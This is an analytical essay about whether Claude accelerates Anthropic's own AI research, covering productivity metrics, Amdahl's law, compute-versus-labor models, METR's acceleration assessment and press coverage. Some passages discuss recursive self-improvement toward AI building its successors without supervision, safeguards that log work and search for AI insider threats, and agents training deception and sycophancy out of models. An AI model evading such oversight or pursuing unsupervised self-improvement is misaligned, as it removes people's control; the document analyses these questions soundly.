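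Hindsight also affects the result. Suppose a training run crashes, and most such crashes are caused by a lack of memory. A researcher checks the memory first, finds nothing wrong and loses an hour before discovering a faulty network card. Checking the memory was sensible, but in hindsight it was a detour. A model that suggested the network card would be judged better than the researcher at that moment, even if it had no good reason for the suggestion. No one followed the models' suggestions to see where they led. The judge knew only where the researcher's path had gone, which makes it easy to favor any suggestion that resembles the eventual answer.

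Anthropic included the 127 strong moments to check the judge. They show that the judge doesn't always prefer Claude's suggestions, but it could still favor them slightly.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge. It amounts to about 17 more wins out of 129. If the two results were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about 1 to 25 percentage points, so Claude probably did improve, but the amount is uncertain. In every case, a person had already chosen what to investigate.

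### The argument over research taste

Anthropic says that people's remaining advantage is research taste, the sense of which problems are worth working on, which findings are reliable and when to give up on an approach. It also acknowledges an objection to its own evidence, that if choosing the problem matters most, Claude could do everything else and still be only a capable assistant.

It replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that kind of work. On this view, progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets the results. Even if Claude never acquires taste, each researcher can direct far more work than before.

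Wen and colleagues go further and suggest that many varied ideas might replace taste. A crude method can outperform an elegant one, so if experiments are easy to run, it may be enough to try all the ideas.

The value of good research taste depends on the price of an experiment. Suppose one idea in 50 works, but a researcher with good taste can pick ideas of which one in five works. If each test costs $20, taste saves $900 per success, which is hardly worth a researcher's time. If each test costs $1 million, taste saves $45 million per success. The experiments in the April study used small models and took less than two hours per training run. Ideas that can only be tested on a large model are much closer to the expensive case.

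Incremental work also needs taste, because someone has to decide what to scale up and which failure to fix first. Anthropic reports that working with Claude has produced far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. That makes choosing among them more important. One of its employees wrote that people's advantage was still in "seeing the bigger picture". In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa was more skeptical of the June evidence and called the technology helpful but not "a great leap".

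Anthropic also argues that taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. Models once failed at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, and now they can do both. But people can judge an explanation of a joke in a minute, while they may need months to find out whether a research problem was a good choice. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, notes that the method is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. Models may still learn taste, but their earlier successes are weak evidence that they will do so soon.

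### Evidence from the second half of 2026

The best evidence for Anthropic's side is a follow-up to the April study. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten faults out of small models. The faults included deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. For seven of the faults, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed methods, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average.

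The researchers got only one attempt per idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved the score without harming the model's general abilities. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck, so it looks better than it is. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest between people and agents.

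Another part of the study avoids these problems. The researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea, which the agents could improve or abandon, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Vague starting points from people had helped a great deal in April, but by August, with a newer model and a different setup, even specific ideas from experienced researchers added nothing measurable.

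Even so, the agents had human guidance. Every run began with a survey of published research, in which earlier researchers had already worked out which approaches were promising, and the agents relied on it heavily. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the same published approach. When the researchers removed the survey from one run, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%, although a single run is weak evidence.

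The follow-up also did better than the April study at moving beyond small models. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, the agent closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. These figures cover only the ten faults the agent was trying to fix, but the model was one Anthropic was developing for release.

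People still chose the faults and the tests that measured them. Wen and colleagues had predicted in April that designing such tests would become the main bottleneck once agents could propose and run experiments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, includes results on this skill. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task where a computer can't check the answer.

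The same results show that models have improved at designing tests. METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". If METR's staff would still not use any of the designs, a design must be able to clear that bar without being useful in practice. But the improvement supports Anthropic's view that judgment can improve like other skills.

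Data from other companies suggest that models also do much worse on everyday work than on neat tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of real tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's time horizons, at a success rate of 80%. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Part of the difference may arise because the estimates were extrapolated from a general index of model ability, not measured by METR. Real tasks can also be hard because the model lacks background knowledge about a project, which is a different problem from poor taste. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before also applies to well-specified tasks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

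By late 2026, Anthropic had a strong case that Claude could choose among methods when someone else had set the goal and the test was easy to run. The skeptics had better evidence on whether it could decide what to measure, and neither side had a good test of whether it could choose which problems to work on. Such a test would have to follow the chosen problems long enough to see which ones led to useful results. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November results, expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish.

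## How far faster coding speeds up AI development

If people still choose problems, wait for training runs and interpret results at the old pace, those parts of the work limit how much faster coding can speed up the whole. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the limit:

Overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project took 100 days, 50 of them spent coding (p = 0.5). If coding becomes eight times as fast (s = 8), those 50 days shrink to 6.25 and the other 50 stay the same. The project now takes 56.25 days, so it is about 1.8 times as fast.

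| Share of the work that AI speeds up (p) | Speedup of that share (s) | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | Unlimited | 2 |
| 90% | 8 | 4.7 |
| 57% | 8 | 2 |
| 67% | 4 | 2 |

Making coding instant would save only the remaining 6.25 days of coding, far less time than extending the eightfold speedup from half of the work to 90% of it would save. To double its overall pace, a company has to speed up about 57% of the work eightfold, or 67% of it fourfold.

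Neither of Anthropic's best-known multiples can be used directly as s. Some of the eightfold rise may come from engineers spending more of the day on code, and the fourfold figure from the March poll is already an estimate of the overall speedup in people's work.

### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law describes a fixed job, but engineers with faster tools change what they do. Suppose coding took half their time, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, such as planning. Their code output could then at most double, however fast coding became. At Anthropic, code output rose eightfold, which Kwa takes as evidence that other work is not a strict bottleneck. That holds only if the extra code is useful, because engineers can spend the saved time building minor tools without easing the bottleneck.

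Records of how researchers spend their time would help settle this. In Kwa's model, if code is a poor substitute for other work, coding must have become about 23 times as fast and now takes 17% of researchers' time. If it is a good substitute, a fivefold speedup would be enough, and coding would take more than 80% of their time.

The formula also does not cover jobs that nobody would have started without AI, such as the 800 API fixes, because there is no pre-AI completion time to compare them with.

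It also doesn't account for running experiments in parallel. Suppose an experiment takes a day to write and four days to run, and coding becomes eight times as fast. A researcher who needs each result before planning the next experiment goes from 5 days per experiment to 4.125, a speedup of only 1.2 times. But if she has eight independent experiments, they used to take 12 days, eight to write them all and four more for the last one to run. Now she can write all eight on the first day and have every result by the end of the fifth, which is 2.4 times as fast. If she keeps writing eight a day, she will have 32 running at any time instead of four, so she will need eight times as many chips.

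### Computing power or researchers

Researchers who model AI progress disagree about how much a shortage of chips would hold back a company with plenty of research labor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research offers a simple formula in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

Research pace = labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of its level without AI. Labor means how many times faster everyone effectively works, and computing power means the chips available for experiments. Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula puts no ceiling on the speedup. Extra labor always helps, but by less and less if the number of chips stays the same.

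Research is also only part of what makes models better. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't provide:

Overall pace = 2/3 × research pace + 1/3

The table applies both steps to several estimates of uplift, with no change in the number of chips.

| Uplift | Where the number comes from | Research pace | Overall pace |
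|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Redwood's guess in the spring of 2026 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2 | Researchers who are twice as productive | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| 2.83 | Kwa's simplest estimate from the eightfold rise | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 4 | Anthropic's March poll | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 5.3 | What doubling the overall pace would take | 2.50 | 2.00 |

The answer depends heavily on the exponents, which are educated guesses. Greenblatt considers it somewhat plausible that labor's exponent is as high as 0.7 or as low as 0.3. Doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of 3.7 at the high value and 21 at the low one. He reports that the required uplift is around 8 in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April, Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, or about 40 if the observed uplift was the poll's figure. For that to be true, labor's exponent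 in Greenblatt's formula would have to be only about 0.25. He was very skeptical of the estimate, and Anthropic had not published its reasoning.

The case for computing power as the main limit is that researchers can propose ideas easily but often need a lot of computing power to test them, especially ideas that pay off only in large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also casts doubt on the split between algorithms and computing power, because much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. A company without the chips for larger runs would then see little of that gain, however many ideas its researchers had. Epoch AI also warns that different statistical assumptions can change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. If algorithms accounted for one-third of progress instead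 of two-thirds, doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 12, not 5.3.

Anthropic expects to need more chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. But Anthropic also needs chips to serve its customers, so this sum can't show how much its research depends on chips.

The case for more labor is that researchers can get more out of the same chips. They can try an idea on a small model first, stop a failing run early, or rewrite slow code. If Claude makes the code for an experiment run twice as fast, the company can run twice as many such experiments on the chips it has. Greenblatt's formula treats labor and computing power as separate, so it leaves this effect out. Labor could also have been scarcer than computing power from the start, if chips sat idle or ran badly chosen experiments because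 nobody had time to prepare better ones.

A formula can't settle either argument, so a better test is whether Anthropic's models have started to improve faster than its growing supply of chips would explain. Anthropic's own safety policy depends on the answer to much the same question.

### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force since 8 July sets a threshold for automated research and development, which Anthropic can meet in two ways.

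Anthropic's policy describes two conditions. The first is having models that could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at double the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation, as opposed to more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

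Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Over two such years, the gain is 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in one year to reach 81, which would take three years at the old rate.

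Developers who are twice as productive would fall well short of this. Even if they doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, algorithms would improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold, for a total gain of 3 × 9 = 27, or one and a half normal years of progress. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because the developers still have to share the same chips for their experiments. With Greenblatt's exponent for labor, it would be about 1.2 normal years in this example.

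Kwa applies the formula to the pace of research alone and calculates that an uplift of about 3.5 would be enough to double it. The policy refers to overall capabilities, so Greenblatt's 5.3 is more relevant.

Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats from insiders, including AI systems. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of Claude's behavior and outside review of its risk reports. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

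### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Anthropic tracks capabilities with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The April system card for Mythos Preview showed the score rising at a steady rate and then faster. The size of the speedup depends on which model is taken as its start. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, growth went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times as fast) if the speedup began with Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.28 times as fast) if it began with Opus 4.6.

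The wide gap between these estimates shows that one new model reveals little about a trend. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump might be a fluke. Anthropic concluded that it was "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI, and that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment.

The bend became harder to dismiss as Anthropic added newer models to the index. Anthropic estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its September system card for Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These estimates cover how much faster the models were improving, whatever the cause.

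The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

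METR's main calculation gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its recent progress is catching up, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

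Even 1.4 would be a real acceleration, but readers can't check most of METR's reasons for preferring a figure near 2. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR saw the redacted material, so its judgment should count for more than the public benchmark data alone would justify.

The same outside team also examined Anthropic's August risk report, which had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking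 that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. An 80% share could still satisfy the policy once the total reached 2, because automation only has to account for a substantial part of the doubling.

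*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the best evidence so far against the view that chips already determine how fast AI develops.

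However, companies use chips for more than training finished models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Counting that growth, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. A rough calculation with Greenblatt's exponents gives a similar answer. If labor and chips for research both grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

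Tadepalli's argument makes AI less important as a direct cause of the acceleration, but not necessarily less important overall. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because Claude could put them to use, the acceleration still depended on Claude. It also depended on Anthropic being able to get the chips, which is why Tadepalli thinks his result favors rules that restrict computing power for research.

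People can also speed up progress by finding a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress across the industry sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before Anthropic had released a reasoning model, so it may be slower than the fastest pace people had achieved without much help from AI. If so, the acceleration would be smaller by the policy's definition than by METR's.

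Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's result. If better software alone has doubled overall progress, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. She assumes that labor and chips matter equally for research, so the labor speedup must be the square of that, or between 4 and 9. The required speedup may now be about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the roughly 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report for their newest internal models.

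The agreement is interesting but weak evidence, because the staff's figure has the same problems as the March poll. The volume of code is another rough check. If the 45-fold rise in Anthropic's November filing counts useful code in the same way as the eightfold figure, Kwa's simplest model gives an uplift of √45, or 6.7, and Greenblatt's formula converts that to an overall pace of 2.2. Correcting for wordier code by the same uncertain factor of 1.83 lowers the uplift to about 5 and the pace to 1.9. This matches METR's estimate almost exactly, but with a modest discount for low-value code the two would no longer match, and at 45 times the old volume there is probably a lot of such code.

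### The warnings in the filings

Anthropic twice changed what it told investors about its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, within fifteen days. In the S-1 of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the S-1/A of 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not found that any current model exceeded it.

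*Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that, in the same filing, Anthropic said it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build its own successors without meaningful human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. The company was considering changes to its policy to keep people in control.

In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed the sentence saying that it had not designated any current model. One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes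 that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic also wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff, so the company must have met the threshold through the expected doubling of the pace of progress.

It makes sense to let expectations count, because by the time a new model scores above the trend, the research that produced it is already months old. If Anthropic waited for several such models before acting, its safeguards would arrive after the acceleration they were meant for. This worry is more than theoretical, since Anthropic has admitted that it missed earlier accelerations.

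But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also kept its forecasts for future models out of METR's public report. METR's range is therefore more useful than the determination for judging how fast Anthropic was improving its models in the autumn of 2026.

### What spending on Claude would add

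The policy's test for whether a model can replace researchers includes the model's cost, because a model that did their work for a hundred times their salaries would not change much. For a similar reason, comparing a company's spending on its own model's work with its payroll can supplement a count of the lines of code the model writes.

Suppose a research team with a monthly payroll of $1 million spends $100,000 a month on AI agents in January and $1 million in June, while the amount of code it merges triples. The spending covers a lot of work that produces no merged code, such as reading old code, analyzing results, reviewing other agents' work and trying ideas that fail. The chips that run the agents could have run experiments or served customers instead, so the increase shows that managers thought the agents' work was worth more than it had been in January.

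The spending figure doesn't show that the managers were right, or that agents did half of the team's work in June. If an agent runs up $10,000 in costs without making progress, the full amount still counts. The figure also depends on prices. If the cost of running a model halves, the same budget buys twice as much work. A company that counts only what it pays for electricity and chips will also report much lower spending than one that uses the price its customers pay.

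Spending would also matter to the dispute over computing power. Greenblatt's formula has separate terms for labor and chips, but agents need chips to do their labor. The more research a company hands to agents, the more they compete with its experiments for chips.

### Why Google DeepMind reported no speed-up

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

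AI can write a high share of the code while progress continues at a steady pace. Amdahl's law allows only a small overall gain if coding was a modest part of the work, or if people still had to guide most of it. In the spring, for example, Anthropic's code per engineer had risen almost sixfold, but the company still judged itself well short of doubling its pace of progress.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, seemed to take a different view in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But he meant AI helping to build its successors, while Anthropic's much stricter definition requires that people play no part.

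With that meaning, his statement doesn't have to contradict the October report. Suppose a lab's index had been rising by 10 points a year, but ideas were getting harder to find, so that without AI it would now rise by only 7. If AI adds the other 3, the index keeps rising by 10, and the lab would correctly report no speed-up even though AI accounted for nearly a third of its gains. Alternatively, the lab's progress may have sped up in the weeks between the two statements, or faster releases may have given that impression.

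There may still be a real difference between the companies. Both used an internal index of capabilities, and Anthropic's bent upward while Google DeepMind's did not. Google DeepMind attributed its above-trend model to computing power, whereas METR ruled out training compute as the explanation at Anthropic. But the two indexes may contain different tests, and METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it added other developers' models, which shows how much the choice of models and scores can matter. Measuring the difference would require scoring both companies' released and unreleased models on the same tests, against the same baseline years.

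## How the press and commentators read the figures

Anthropic warned in June that its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Of ten news reports that covered the publication, nine gave the figure, but only two of those mentioned the warning in their own reporting. Several also misstated what the 80% refers to, or described a proposal for the option of a pause as a demand for a pause.

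Five of the ten reports are from Axios, Scientific American, The Decoder, Fortune (by Nolan) and DeepLearning.AI (*RSI Is the New AGI*). Three are from technology sites: The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* and HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. The other two are *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* in The Statesman, an Indian newspaper, and 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力* on Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

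| Report | Claude's share | Baseline for the eightfold rise | Warning about lines of code | The pause proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Not given | Not given | No | Not mentioned |
| Nolan | More than 80% | "Before 2025" | No | Headline: "urges a global pause"; conditions in the text |
| Scientific American | More than 80% | "A few years ago" | No | An option, later "the call for a pause" |
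| The Next Web | More than 80% | 2024 | No | A verifiable way to pause |
| Tom's Hardware | More than 80% | 2021–2025 | No | An option |
| The Decoder | Headline: over 90%; text: more than 80% | 2024 | Yes | An option |
| *RSI Is the New AGI* | 80% | First quarter of 2023 | No | A revived "idea of a global, temporary pause" |
| The Statesman | More than 80% | 2021–2025 | No | A coordinated way to slow down or pause |
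| HotHardware | More than 80% | 2024 | Yes | Headline: "Wants To Hit Pause" |
| 龙 | More than 80% | 2024 | Only in a translation of Anthropic's text | Headline: an AI giant calls for a global pause |

The Decoder gave the fullest account of the ten. It included the 2024 baseline, the warning, the staff poll and Anthropic's reasons for thinking the poll result was too high, but its headline had the most inflated number. HotHardware also included the warning, but called the rise in code an "increase in productivity" a few lines later.

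### What changed in the retelling

The headline "Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code" is accurate if "its" means Anthropic's. Many readers will take it to mean Claude's, and Tom's Hardware explicitly wrote that Claude "is building itself". Training produces a model like Claude by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody writes the model line by line. The code that engineers and Claude write prepares the data, runs the training, tests the result and delivers answers to customers. The 80% also includes code that has little to do with any model, such as a fix to the login page of claude.ai.

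The Statesman defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system rewriting its own code and upgrading its own abilities. Anthropic uses the term for a system that designs and builds its successor, which takes experiments, data and a great deal of computing power as well as code. The company is partly responsible for the confusion, since it chose the title *When AI builds itself*.

The differences between baselines barely affect the multiple, because code per engineer stayed flat until the end of 2024. Only a baseline that includes 2025 would lower it, and the wording that includes 2025 came from Anthropic's own introduction. Tom's Hardware quoted that wording but applied it to "the typical engineer", a phrase from a different sentence of the report, where the baseline is 2024.

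The baseline affects how fast the change seems. An eightfold rise is three doublings, or one every 13 months over the 39 months from the first quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2026. But nearly all of the rise happened in the last 18 months of that period, which makes it one doubling every six months. A reader who learns that engineers produce eight times as much code as "a few years ago" will therefore picture a much slower change than the one Anthropic recorded.

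Treating the volume of code as a measure of productivity is a more serious mistake, because it changes the conclusion. The Next Web introduced the eightfold rise with the words "The productivity gains are stark", and DeepLearning.AI put it under the label "Rising productivity". Neither reported that Anthropic itself considered the eightfold figure too high as a measure of productivity. The Next Web did report the staff poll, whose median estimate was about half as high, but DeepLearning.AI left it out.

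The Next Web also wrote that Claude "matched the human's judgment" 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April. In that test, Claude had to beat the researcher's choice, and Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was about to go off course. Without that detail, the 64% figure seems to measure research judgment in general. The Decoder explained how Anthropic had picked the moments.

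On the pause, the headlines were usually stronger than the articles under them. Anthropic had asked for the ability to pause, rather than for a pause itself. Nolan's article set out the conditions correctly, but its headline referred to urging a global pause. Axios left out the proposal and overstated a different point. It opened by attributing to Anthropic the claim that AI will soon be able to advance itself without people, although Anthropic had written that such a future was not inevitable.

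News coverage dropped the qualifications on the over-90% figure in two steps. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated that Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, counting scripts and experimental code. The Decoder used the figure in a headline as something Anthropic "says" and explained its source in the article. TokenFeed, a small news site, then wrote that Anthropic had published "internal data confirming" the figure. The internal data in the June report gave more than 80%. Anthropic did report more than 90% in its autumn filings, but for September.

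In the summer, a viral post marked "BREAKING" claimed that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had revealed that 80% of the company's engineers had "moved to agents". It asked readers whether their own engineering organization was three months or three years behind Anthropic. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traced the number to the June report, where it refers to code, not engineers, and could not find an original source for the supposed statement by Amodei.

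The share of engineers who work with agents can't be calculated from the share of code Claude writes. If two engineers on a team of ten run agents that together produce 800 lines a day, and the other eight type 25 lines each, Claude writes 80% of the team's 1,000 lines, but only 20% of the engineers work with agents. If all ten had Claude write 80% of their code, its share would be the same, but every engineer would be working with agents.

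Old figures can also be reported as new. Anthropic published new figures in September 2026, but the 80% share and the eightfold rise were published in June, so an item from September that presents either as new is wrong. Anthropic's September publication, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. The figure that reached the headlines was 26%, as in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The 80% figure, for May, is the share of merged lines that Claude wrote, and the 26% figure is the share of research and development work that Claude leads. A model can write most of the code for a project that a person leads, so the two figures do not show that Claude's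 role shrank between May and September.

### An early sign, or just faster coding

Clark, who wrote the June report with Favaro, reads the figures as a sign of what is coming. He told Axios that the big story was that "AI progress is going to speed up in coming years", contrary to what some people think. He considered this especially promising for science and medicine. He also said that societies would need tools to check that AI systems' work is correct and in line with human intentions.

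According to The Statesman, Clark also told BBC News that "fully self-written code" could be possible within two years. 龙 has a fuller version, in which he says this kind of technology has never existed but he believes it could arrive in the next two years or even sooner. In context, he seems to mean recursive self-improvement, a much bigger step than code written entirely by AI. 龙 printed the remark in a list of excerpts from Anthropic's report, but the report doesn't contain it and dates recursive self-improvement only "20XX?". The two-year estimate is therefore Clark's own, and it is compatible with the odds he gave in May for a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

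The critics mostly accept that Claude writes a lot of code but doubt that much follows from it. Noah Giansiracusa, the mathematician who found the technology helpful but no great leap, told Scientific American that he saw no cause for concern. "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't," he said. Later evidence on that point supports Clark, since METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. Giansiracusa's doubt about the June evidence itself was better supported, because AI can write most of a company's code without the company progressing any faster, as Google DeepMind reported of its own work in October.

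Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote on Bluesky that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". DeepLearning.AI quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, and reports that the Japanese company Sakana AI opened a laboratory devoted to it. The phrase's popularity doesn't make Anthropic's data wrong, but it has made the phrase less precise, since some companies now use it for any AI that helps to build AI.

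Several other skeptics disagreed with Anthropic more about timing than about the numbers. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, Arun Rao of the University of California, Los Angeles, expects "a longer journey than Anthropic expects", and the policy researcher Miles Brundage says he is less convinced by the idea than many of his peers. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, points to shortages of data and computing power. In its November assessment, METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, which partly answers Barnett. But if much of the recent acceleration came from extra chips for experiments, as Tadepalli argues, Barnett may be right that computing power is the constraint, even if it is not yet limiting progress.

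Anthropic concedes that people still choose the goals. Clark and the critics disagree about whether faster execution is enough to keep speeding up research, or whether the search for good ideas will hold research back.

A commenter on Kwa's LessWrong post wrote that their product development team can test more ideas more quickly than before, but finds good ones "about as often". That could mean as often per idea tested or as often per month. If one idea in ten is good and the team now tests 40 a month instead of ten, it finds four good ideas a month instead of one, and faster coding has quadrupled its useful results. If it still finds one a month no matter how many it tests, faster coding has only sped up the testing. Clark's reading depends on AI research being like the first case. Line counts would rise equally in both cases, because the team would write four times as much test code.

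By November, some forecasters had gone further than Clark. Responding to METR's assessment, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wrote that "a naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He thought progress was several months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. He added that the estimates could be wrong and that bottlenecks could still appear.

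The word "naive" is an important qualification, because a doubled pace on well-specified tasks shows only that people and Claude together improve models faster. Predicting a process without people also requires assuming that models will learn to choose problems and judge results on roughly the same schedule, and METR's assessment contains little evidence about that. Lorica considers the central finding significant but thinks it is unclear how far it applies to more complex work.

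### Promotion and the share sale

The figures appeared three days after Anthropic submitted its confidential draft S-1, and Nolan reported that some observers suspected an attempt to "stir up hype" before the sale. A reader of Tom's Hardware expressed the same suspicion in an imaginary quotation from Anthropic's marketing department: "Our product is so dang good, we cry ourselves to sleep at night". Anthropic had recently overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI laboratory, at $965 billion. According to The Statesman, its revenue was on track for $50 billion a year by the end of June, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. A claim that Claude speeds up its own development could help to justify such a valuation, because investors will pay more for a lead that widens by itself. The claim also advertises Claude Code.

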